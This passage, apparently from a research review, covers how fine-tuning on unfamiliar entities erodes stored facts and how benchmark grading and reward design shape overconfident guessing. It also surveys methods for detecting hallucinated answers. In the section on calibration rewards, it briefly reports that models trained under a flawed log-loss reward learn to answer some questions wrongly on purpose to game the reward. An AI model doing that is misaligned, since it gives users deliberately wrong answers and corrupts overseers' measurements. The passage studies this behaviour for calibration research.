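Zucchet and colleagues took the model that had learned about 64,000 people and fine-tuned it on biographies of new ones. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, while it had learned very little about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. The model eventually learned about the new people, but much more slowly than it lost its knowledge of the original ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped it recover some of this knowledge but did not prevent the initial drop.

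Fine-tuning on people the model had already been trained on did no such harm. In another run, the training data covered 128,000 people, including 8,000 "celebrities" who appeared eight times as often as the rest. After pre-training, the model's accuracy on the other 120,000 was only about 50%. Fine-tuning on those people raised it to nearly 70%.

Zucchet and colleagues attribute the damage partly to overconfidence about people absent from the training data, which takes many steps to correct. Cross-entropy training raises the model's score for the right value in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers the score for every other value in proportion to that value's probability. Suppose there are 100 equally common majors. If the model gives each major a 1% probability for a new person, one biography raises the right major's score by 0.99 units and lowers each other major's score by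 0.01. Over many new people these changes cancel out, because each major is right as often as the model predicts. If the model instead gives an arbitrary major a 90% probability, that major is still nearly always wrong, and each time it is wrong its score falls by 0.90. These decreases accumulate, so the early updates mostly reduce the model's confidence.

Making a model less confident about strangers can also make it less confident about the people it has stored. In the three-person memory described earlier, lowering β reduces the expected loss on the stranger but raises the loss on stored people. Zucchet and colleagues did not test this mechanism, but it would fit their observation that the loss on the original people rose close to the no-knowledge baseline while the model still got some of those people's attributes right.

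Learning new people seems to cause the collapse by corrupting the stored associations themselves, rather than by changing attention. The attention patterns stayed stable throughout fine-tuning. A toy network with no attention, just one hidden layer of 256 units, showed a similar loss. It had memorised 8,192 random key–value pairs, and it quickly lost old pairs when it trained on new ones.

### Which stored facts suffer

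Fine-tuning does similar damage to real language models. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, even with repeated sampling. Then they fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

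The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The unknown facts did little harm if training stopped early, before the model had learned many of them. With longer training, accuracy on the test questions fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. When all the fine-tuning facts were unknown, accuracy on the test facts the model had known best fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training.

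The errors these studies call hallucinations are better described as forgetting, because the model used to answer the same questions correctly. The studies show how learning about unfamiliar entities affects existing knowledge, not how the model answers questions about entities it still hasn't seen.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people with four attributes each so that they could control what the model knew. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of them, kept 1,000 of those for testing, and then fine-tuned the model on questions about the attributes. When every fine-tuning question about one attribute, such as people's majors, concerned unknown people, the model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for the test people, whom it had already learned about. The drop was much smaller when some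 of the questions about that attribute concerned known people, so the overall share of new facts poorly predicts the harm.

Dang and colleagues also found that attention to people's names fell as accuracy did, unlike in the biography model. When they penalized changes to the attention layers' output, the model forgot less about the affected attribute, which suggests that attention contributes to the forgetting. The results may differ because Zucchet and colleagues kept the biography format throughout training, whereas Dang and colleagues were also teaching a general-purpose model to answer questions. Ending the training with a small set of known facts restored attention to the names and most of the lost accuracy.

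In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested why the forgetting happens. They invented places and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B which country each was in, varying only the places' names. Some names recombined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others were random identifiers. Two intermediate versions replaced one or two pieces of a realistic name with pieces of an identifier. The table shows the results for 10,000 new facts.

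| Name of the new place | Similarity to real cities inside the model before fine-tuning | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Training on a million new facts lowered the score by 39 points when the facts used realistic names, but by no more than 4 when they used random identifiers. If the model had run short of memory in general, both kinds of name would have been harmful. The same is true if it had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge, since both kinds gave it equal practice at doing so.

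Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a key-value memory like the one in the previous section. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also changes the score of "Greece" for Milan:

change in score for the stored place = learning rate × effect on that answer × overlap between the two names' keys

The overlap is large for Bergadena and Milan but small for a random identifier and Milan. Overconfidence about unfamiliar entities can therefore make the corrections larger, but which entities they affect depends on how similar the names are. Invented people in the biography data share first names and surnames with people the model has stored facts about, so the overlap is probably considerable.

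Forgetting is also avoidable. In a separate test with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown real facts, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on other known facts by about 15 points. Kaplan and colleagues reduced this loss to about 2 points by penalising the model when its output probabilities moved away from those of an earlier copy. The model still learned nearly all the new facts.

### The default guess for unfamiliar questions

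Fine-tuning also affects answers about entities that appear in neither the pretraining nor the fine-tuning data. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace et al., 2024) proposes that a model learns a "blind guess" from the fine-tuning questions it can't answer. This is the single distribution of answers that minimizes total loss on those questions when the model ignores their content. In supervised fine-tuning, the blind guess matches how often each answer occurs among those questions.

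Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two versions of a multiple-choice dataset. In both, the right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The right answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in the first version, but in the second, half were B and half were C. As test questions became less familiar, the average probabilities from the model trained on the first version approached 25% for each letter, while those from the model trained on the second approached 50% each for B and C.

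The biography model behaved differently. Its loss on people absent from its training data rose above the baseline, which is the loss a blind guess would have given. A likely reason is that Kang and colleagues' model was trained on unfamiliar questions after it had acquired its knowledge, when hedging on them reduced its loss, whereas the biography model was shown almost no new people by that stage. The contrast supports the idea that models remain overconfident about unfamiliar people because training rarely includes them.

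This evidence is not conclusive, because a model that confidently picked a random letter for each question would produce the same averages as one that gave every letter a 25% probability. Kang and colleagues also defined unfamiliar questions by how badly the pre-trained model answered them, so many probably concerned entities in its training data.

A blind guess can mislead a user even when it is well calibrated. When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give the true answer to every trivia question, it learned to always give an answer, and it gave specific wrong answers more often as the questions became less familiar.

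### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

The obvious remedy is to make abstention the default. Kang and colleagues relabelled the unfamiliar trivia questions in the fine-tuning data with "I don't know", and the model then abstained more often the less familiar a test question was. When they gave the same number of randomly chosen questions that label instead, abstention no longer depended on familiarity. A developer therefore has to find out what a particular model knows before writing its refusal examples.

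When Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on true answers, it answered every test question and got 43.0% right. When they replaced the answers it didn't know, half of the training data, with "I don't know", it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from 570 to 224, but right answers also fell from 430 to 363. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the benefit from a right one. The tradeoff is worse when names predict attributes, as in the surname experiment, because models then refuse more questions about people they know.

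### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The rest of a model's training can also weaken its tendency to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks encourage guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit for abstaining, but its rubric can still rank an abstention below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Developers who select models by these scores will tend to select ones that guess.

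Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 0 points for "I don't know". If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when p is above the stated threshold. A penalty of 1 point corresponds to a threshold of 50%, 3 points to 75% and 9 points to 90%.

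In the earlier example, 300 of the 1,000 birthday questions are about strangers. If the model knows the other 700 dates, its expected score under right-or-wrong grading is 700.8 points if it guesses the strangers' birthdays and 700 if it abstains on them. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, the expected score with guessing drops to about 402, while the score with abstaining stays at 700.

Reinforcement learning can magnify a lucky guess, so even a difference of 0.8 points in 1,000 could shape a model. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes GRPO, a common method that samples several responses to a question and weights each by its reward minus their average reward, divided by the standard deviation. If one of 16 responses names the right birthday, it gets a weight of about +3.9 and every other response gets −0.26, including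 any "I don't know". If all 16 fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question, so its wrong guesses go uncorrected. For a stranger's birthday, at least one of 16 random guesses is right only about 4% of the time, but guesses succeed far more often on questions with fewer plausible answers.

A more serious objection is that grading explains why a model answers but not why it is confident, since hesitant and confident guesses earn the same score. The threshold rule also assumes that the model can estimate well how likely its answer is to be correct. If it assigns 90% probability to an arbitrary date, it will answer at a threshold of 75% and lose points, unless training on such questions teaches it otherwise.

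Kang and colleagues showed that rewards can teach a model to abstain on unfamiliar questions. A right answer scored 2 points and a wrong one −3. As questions became less familiar, the model guessed more often if abstaining also scored −3, and abstained more often if it scored 0. With the score of 0, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 60% confident. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each fixed penalty trains a model for just one confidence threshold, while users may want different ones.

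Training a model to follow a range of confidence thresholds has proved harder. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) put Kalai and colleagues' instruction in the prompt, drew the confidence threshold t at random for each training question, and used the matching penalty as the reward. The model's refusal and hallucination rates barely changed with the threshold. Scoring that removes an incentive to guess therefore does not by itself produce a model that adjusts to the penalty for a wrong answer.

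Penalties can also make a model refuse too often. To prevent this in models that search for information, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) estimates beforehand how often the model can answer each training question, and reduces the reward for refusing when a batch contains too many refusals.

### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from GPT-4. OpenAI's 2023 curves, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, compare the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice options A to D with its accuracy. The two matched well after pre-training and less well after reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues later found a similar pattern for whole answers. These measurements average over many questions, so they do not show how confident the models were about entities absent from their training data.

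Results differ for stated confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-7B to give a confidence figure with each answer, before and after reinforcement learning on HotpotQA, a set of questions with accompanying passages. They removed some of the relevant passages so that many questions lacked the necessary evidence. They then sorted the answers into ten confidence bands and measured calibration error as the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

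| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward that includes confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The pre-trained model's stated confidence was far too high, even though base models are usually well calibrated when researchers measure confidence by how often they repeat an answer. After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the calibration error almost exactly equalled the share of wrong answers, 37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere, as it would if the model stated about 100% confidence every time. The trained model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50).

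Damani and colleagues' alternative reward subtracts a penalty for misplaced confidence. If the model states confidence q, the reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability. If it guesses a stranger's birthday, its expected reward is about −0.81 when it states 90% confidence and almost zero when it states 0.27%, the true chance of being right.

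*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging the threshold rule over many values of t gives rewards that encourage both accuracy and honest confidence. Weighting each threshold by 2(1 − t) gives exactly Damani and colleagues' reward.

Other plausible rewards can favor wrong answers. Suppose the confidence penalty is the logarithmic loss used in pre-training. A model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 if it reports 30% confidence. It could get almost zero by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting almost no confidence. Tan and colleagues found that models learn to answer some questions wrongly on purpose under rewards with this flaw.

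*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* notes that, even with a well-designed reward, this kind of reinforcement learning learns only from confidence values the model actually produces. If a model states at least 95% confidence in every sampled response about a person it doesn't know, it never receives the higher reward that stating 1% would have earned. Damani and colleagues' training also taught doubt mainly through missing passages, a gap the model can see in the prompt. A question about an entity absent from the training data has no such visible gap, and the calibration error of 0.21 on other datasets suggests that the training transfers only in part.

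## Detecting an invented answer from a single query

Further training only partly teaches a model to output "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, so some invented answers still reach users. A detector tries to catch them by scoring each answer and flagging those above a threshold. For a single query, it can base the score on the probabilities of the words in the answer, additional answers to the same question, expressions of doubt in the model's output, or the model's internal activations.

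### Token probabilities

The simplest detectors use only the probabilities the model gave to tokens as it wrote. One score is the average of −log p over the answer's tokens, where p is each token's probability. The exponential of that average is the perplexity. Another score is the average entropy of the next-token predictions, which is high when many continuations were plausible. Both scores can be computed from one answer, but some companies don't reveal the probabilities needed.

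These scores mix uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. Suppose a model writes "She was born in Lima" about two people, and both times gives the first four words probabilities of 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%. It gives "Lima" 99% for a person who appears in its training data and 5% for one who doesn't. The average of −log p is 0.38 for the first person and 0.98 for the second, so the score separates them. But if the true sentence about the first person had opened with a word the model gave only 2%, its score would also have been 0.98.

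Token probability and entropy detect hallucinations poorly in long answers. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 157 biographies by ChatGPT, divided into 18,785 short units, which the paper calls entities although many are ordinary words. About 15% of the units were hallucinated. When computed with Llama3-8B, the two scores each had an AUROC of only 0.57.

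Hallucinations were most common at the ends of sentences, with 36% of the last six words hallucinated but only 9% of the first six. Uncertainty measured from token probabilities is instead highest at the start, because a sentence can begin in many ways but its later words follow from the earlier ones. For example, once a biography has named the wrong country, a city in that country becomes a likely continuation. Focus, the best of the five methods, scores only keywords such as names and carries uncertainty forward from earlier words. It reached 0.78, but at its best threshold only 38% of the units it flagged were hallucinated.

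ChatGPT wrote the biographies, but other models computed these scores. The scores therefore measure how unlikely those models rated ChatGPT's text, which may differ from how confident ChatGPT was.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Semantic entropy, like semantic confidence, avoids the wording problem by grouping repeated answers by meaning. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) compute the entropy of all the groups' probabilities instead of taking the largest group's share.

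Suppose ten replies about a birthday include four that mean 3 July, three that mean 15 June, two that mean 1 January and one that means 9 May. Estimating each group's probability by its share of the replies gives

semantic entropy = −(0.4 log 0.4 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 1.28 nats

The entropy estimate is 0 if all ten replies agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. It can't go higher with ten replies, even if the model gives all 365 dates the same probability, which makes the true entropy 5.90.

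If the model assigns 90% probability to an arbitrary date, there is a 35% chance that all ten replies will name that date and the score will be 0. More samples would reveal the other 10%, but they would not show whether the 90% was justified. A model that replies "I don't know" ten times also scores 0, which Ji and colleagues treat as an artefact of the measure.

### Stated confidence

A detector can also use the doubt expressed in the reply, either by asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage or by having a second model judge the wording. Ji and colleagues had a larger Llama model rate the doubt in several answers to each question and averaged the ratings. They compared this average with semantic entropy for three models of seven or eight billion parameters on three sets of short factual questions.

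Semantic entropy and stated doubt often disagreed. In Llama-3.1-8B, their correlation was 0.59 on the trivia questions in TriviaQA but only 0.05 on another question set, PopQA. Neither was consistently better at finding hallucinations. Semantic entropy did better for Llama on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.72, while stated doubt did much better for Qwen2.5-7B on PopQA, at 0.76 against 0.53. A detector combining them beat both in eight of the nine pairings of model and question set.

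Ji and colleagues also found a single direction in the models' activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) that controls how much doubt the models express. By adding this direction to the activations, they brought the doubt expressed in the wording closer to the semantic entropy. This reduced confident hallucinations by about 30% on average, though it didn't give the models any missing facts. In Llama, confident hallucinations fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of answers, correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%, and refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%.

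How useful a model's stated confidence is for finding errors depends on how the model was trained. It was useless for this after training with the right-or-wrong rewards that Damani and colleagues tested.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer and converts it to a probability:

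p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the vector of activations at one token, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training fits w and b to answers labelled true or false. The probe then scores each token as the model writes it, with almost no extra computation.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on about 25,000 answers. For the long answers, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name, date or citation and labelled it as supported or unsupported. The probes score each token, and an entity gets the highest score among its tokens. The table gives the AUROC of each method on long answers and on TriviaQA for two Llama models. The LoRA probe was trained together with a small add-on to the model.

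| Method | Long answers, 8B | Long answers, 70B | TriviaQA, 8B | TriviaQA, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Token entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Probes had a clear advantage on long answers, but the best caught only about 70% of hallucinated entities at a threshold that also flagged 10% of supported ones. Obeso and colleagues also stopped the 70B model and substituted "I don't know" whenever a token's score crossed a threshold. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

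The labels are imperfect too. In a check, the labelling system caught 81% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. An "unsupported" label also doesn't mean that the entity was absent from the training data, because models make mistakes about entities that appeared there.

Probes trained on one model's answers worked almost as well on answers from other models, with the AUROC usually falling by 0.02 to 0.04. A probe on one model can't access the knowledge stored in another, so it may be detecting that a claim is unfamiliar to the model it runs on, or that the claim resembles the kind models tend to invent.

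*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results from linear probes on seven models with 117 million to seven billion parameters. It compares the probes with a confidence score based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens, using 500 TriviaQA questions. The confidence score did better than the probes in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The gap was largest for Pythia-6.9B, where the confidence score had an AUROC of 0.76 and the probe had 0.66.

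The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Token entropy also slightly beat the linear probe in Obeso and colleagues' 8B model on TriviaQA. Obeso and colleagues' probes had far more training data, and their clearest gains came on long answers, which Roy and colleagues did not test. Probes have the advantage that they can work before the model writes anything, but this early signal was modest in Roy and colleagues' tests, with an AUROC of 0.63 in Qwen2.5-7B, for example.

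Roy and colleagues also tried to correct hallucinations by steering along the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones. They tested six steering strengths in each model, and none corrected a single wrong answer. The direction may accompany errors without causing them, or the intervention may have been too crude, since it changed only one layer at one position. The model never learned an unseen person's birthday, so no intervention of this kind could reliably produce it, and a more realistic goal is to make the model abstain.

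### Features that mark known and unknown entities

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal signal of whether a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if the model got them all wrong, and they dropped the cases in between.

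To search the activations, they used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers can often tell what it represents from the texts that activate it. For each feature, Ferrando and colleagues computed

separation = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

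Reversing the subtraction gives features for known names. Ranking each feature by its lowest separation across the four types of entity finds the general ones, and the best of these were in the middle layers. One feature for unknown names activated on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", but not on the real names. On the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the features for unknown names activated more often and those for known names less often.

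The researchers then changed the features to test whether they affect behaviour. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also refused to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. In one case, it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

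These additions were about twice the size of the model's normal activations, so they show what the features can do, not how much they normally do. A version of the model that could no longer write to the unknown-name direction refused far less often, which is better evidence of the features' normal role.

Strengthening the unknown-name feature also reduced later layers' attention to the name, including in the attention heads that retrieve attributes. This partly shuts down the recall circuit described earlier.

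Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, and the same features control refusals in the chat model, so fine-tuning seems to have reused an existing signal. Pre-training may have taught the model to recognise unfamiliar names because ordinary text, unlike the biography data, keeps introducing new ones throughout training. But a model can have this signal without reporting it reliably. When asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity, Gemma 2 2B still favoured "yes".

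In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a related mechanism seems to make refusal the default. A group of "can't answer" features activates whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. If the user asks which sport "Michael Batkin", an unknown name, plays, the "can't answer" features stay active and the model apologises instead of answering. For Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress them, and the model replies "Basketball". Artificially activating those suppressing features during the Batkin question makes the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

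This account is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than normal activity.

Such a mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but does not know the requested fact. Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised the name of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, but when asked for one of his papers, it named a famous deep-learning paper that he did not write. Some of the known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

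An unseen person with a familiar name could cause the same failure. For example, a shopkeeper called Michael Jordan may be absent from the training data even though his name appears in it. If the question gives no other clue, the known-name features could switch off the refusal, and the model could answer with a fact about the basketball player. A name that resembles a known one might also activate these features weakly. The response to "Michael Joordan" shows that one extra letter can be enough to prevent this, but a single example doesn't establish how often the features make mistakes.

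Ferrando and colleagues separately looked for features that predict wrong answers, excluding refusals. The best one in an earlier Gemma chat model also activates on text about undisclosed or unknown information. Its activation just before the model answers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. This signal is useful, but much weaker than the near-total control over refusals might suggest.

### Which errors detectors find

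A detector's overall score can hide poor performance on confident errors. Kim and colleagues tested seven uncertainty-based detectors on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They counted three categories: semantic illusions, which at least one rephrasing of the question corrects; confabulations, which no rephrasing corrects; and expressed uncertainty, where the model never answers correctly but expresses doubt on at least one variant of the question.

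They labelled the errors twice, once using only variants that asked for an answer and once with an added variant that told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

| | Confabulations | Semantic illusions | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, answer-only variants | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of errors, with "I don't know" variant | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Missed by detectors, answer-only variants | 34% | 36% | 23% |
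| Missed by detectors, with "I don't know" variant | 50% | 36% | 31% |

When allowed to say "I don't know", the model did so in most of the cases where it had otherwise confabulated, which revealed its uncertainty. In the few remaining cases, it still gave a wrong answer. These are the closest match to confident hallucinations, and the detectors missed half of them. This figure is imprecise because the detectors' miss rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

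The detectors gave their highest average scores to questions labeled as expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure because an admission of doubt is not a hallucination by their definition. But a question gets this label if the model expresses doubt under any variant, so its reply to the original question may still be a wrong answer with no expression of doubt, and flagging that reply would help a user.

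Detectors that relied on wording were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding confabulations, which contain no expression of doubt. Among the uncertainty-based detectors, those that used internal activations found the most confabulations. This supports using probes to detect confident errors, though each group contained only a few methods.

### Detectability and model size

The errors that larger models still make could be harder to detect. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models with about three million to 1.6 billion parameters on simple facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. They then trained detectors on each model's answers to questions from its own training data. Larger models trained for longer hallucinated less, but the detectors scored worse on the hallucinations that remained.

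Hron and colleagues scored detectors by the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations and recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags. This area depends on how common hallucinations are, although they write that it does not. Take a detector that flags 70% of hallucinations and 10% of correct answers. If half of all answers are hallucinations, its precision is about 88%. If only 5% are, its precision falls to 27%, even though it recognises each kind of answer as well as before. A random detector's area under the curve equals the hallucination rate. Some of the decline in scores for larger models therefore comes from those models making fewer errors, and the published curves don't show how much. The experiment covered only facts in the training data, so it does not show whether hallucinations about unseen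 entities become harder to detect.

AUROC does not have this problem, because it compares hallucinations with correct answers whatever their proportions. In Obeso and colleagues' results on TriviaQA, the AUROC of token entropy fell from 0.94 for the 8B model to 0.84 for the 70B model, and the scores for perplexity and semantic entropy also fell by about 0.10. This may be because the larger model no longer makes the low-confidence errors that are easiest to catch. But over the same range, the linear probe, which reads the model's activations rather than its output, improved from 0.92 to 0.95.

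Size also matters when choosing a model to check answers. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on five models and found that probes on larger models generally worked better, but that answers from larger models were harder for every probe to judge. The researchers suggest that a larger model may state true facts that a smaller model hasn't learned, causing the smaller model's probe to classify them as invented.

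In Roy and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the AUROC of confidence rose with model size, from 0.58–0.65 in models with under 200 million parameters to about 0.75 in those with around seven billion. The smallest models got about nine in ten questions wrong, so they had little knowledge for their confidence to reflect. The evidence therefore does not support a simple rule that hallucinations become harder to detect as models grow, and none of these comparisons tests unseen entities separately.

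### When confidence cannot separate strangers from known people

Suppose a model gives its top answer 95% probability whether or not it knows the person. Perplexity, entropy and agreement among samples then have the same distribution for known and unknown people, so their AUROC is 0.5. Sampling more answers measures the 95% more precisely but doesn't help separate the two groups. A probe could still work if the model's activations carry some trace of whether the name is familiar. Otherwise the detector needs outside information, such as a web search. Informative surnames, described earlier, create a milder version of this problem.

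Even when the groups differ on average, the difference may be too small to judge individual answers. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared the pooled token entropies of hallucinated responses with those of faithful ones in 80 experiments, using ten models, eight question sets and 500 responses per experiment. The two distributions differed significantly in 72 experiments.

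The difference was typically small, with a median Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions) of 0.10. At that distance, the shares of hallucinated and faithful tokens above even the best threshold differ by only ten percentage points, such as 40% and 30%. With 10,000 independent tokens in each group, a gap of two points would be statistically significant, so a significant difference between the groups is little evidence that one can classify a single response well.

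To score whole responses, Villani and colleagues combined the average token entropy with the highest:

score = √(F(average entropy) × F(highest entropy))

where F(x) is the share of tokens in a reference set with an entropy of x or less. For the two models with detailed results, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, the AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.79 across the question sets. These figures may be slightly optimistic because the same responses served as the reference set and the test.

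The researchers acknowledge that their test cannot work when a model gives a hallucination such high probability that its entropies look like those of a faithful answer. The test is also weaker on responses of fewer than ten tokens, which would include most bare answers to questions about a birthday or birthplace. At an AUROC of 0.65, within the range they measured, a detector ranks a faithful answer as more suspicious than a hallucinated one 35% of the time.

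## Detecting it from a batch of queries

If a score ranks an invented answer as more suspicious than a supported one only 55% of the time, it is nearly useless for judging a single answer. Over several hundred answers, though, it can still show that many of them are about entities absent from the training data.

Zucchet and colleagues used two measurements, loss and average confidence, and both can be turned into tests for a batch of queries. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative unless a source is named.

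### With the correct answers

A tester who has the correct answers can compute two statistics for each group of entities:

excess loss = average loss − no-knowledge baseline

calibration gap = average confidence − share of answers that are right

The earlier model that puts 90% on an arbitrary one of 100 majors has an excess loss of 2.22 nats. A small sample is enough to estimate this well, because nearly every stranger has the same loss. With ten strangers, the standard error (the typical error due to chance) is about 0.21 nats. The model has 90% confidence and 1% accuracy, so its calibration gap is 89 percentage points.

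The calibration gap is easier to measure than excess loss. It requires only the model's confidence in its answer and whether that answer was right, while excess loss requires the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which may not appear in its output. A few dozen graded answers are often enough. If 30 answers about strangers are all wrong, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that accuracy on such people is below about 10%. If the model's average confidence was 60%, the gap is at least about 50 points.

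The tester has to group the queries by something known before grading, such as where the names came from. Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy among the wrong answers alone doesn't show that a model is overconfident, because accuracy in that group is zero by definition and even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident.

### Without the correct answers

A tester who doesn't have the correct answers can compare the model's confidence on the batch with its confidence on a reference set of entities that appear in its training data. A permutation test can be used for this comparison without assuming that the confidence scores follow a particular distribution.

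1. Choose reference entities that resemble the batch in everything except whether the model saw them. They should be the same kind of entity, with similar names and the same attribute in question.
2. Ask the same question about every entity, with the same prompt and settings. Record one confidence score per entity, and record refusals too.
3. Subtract the batch's average confidence from the reference set's.
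4. Pool all the scores, deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute the difference again. Repeat this 10,000 times.
5. Count the shuffles in which the difference was at least as large as the real one. Add 1 and divide by 10,001. The result is the p-value, the chance of a difference this large if the two sets were interchangeable.
6. Repeat the test with a fresh batch of known entities, collected in the same way as the real batch. If known entities also give small p-values, the reference set is a poor match.

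With few scores, the tester can check every regrouping. Suppose four reference entities score 0.95, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.88, and three entities in the batch score 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. There are 35 ways to choose three of the seven scores, and only the real grouping gives the batch such a low average, so the p-value is 1/35, or about 3%.

If the tester also has scores for entities known to be absent from the training data, they can run a likelihood-ratio test. For each answer, the tester divides the probability of its score for an absent entity by the probability of that score for a known entity, then multiplies these ratios over the batch. The table shows this calculation for an illustrative batch of 20 answers.

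| Confidence | Share of known entities | Share of strangers | Ratio per answer | Answers in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 10 |
| Middle | 15% | 30% | 2 | 6 |
| Low | 5% | 20% | 4 | 4 |

The product is 0.625¹⁰ × 2⁶ × 4⁴, or about 149. These scores are therefore about 149 times as probable if all 20 entities are unfamiliar to the model as if all 20 are familiar. No single answer contributes a factor of more than 4. If the shares in the table are right, no other test based on these scores can detect more batches of entirely unfamiliar entities at the same rate of false alarms.

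### Why pooling works

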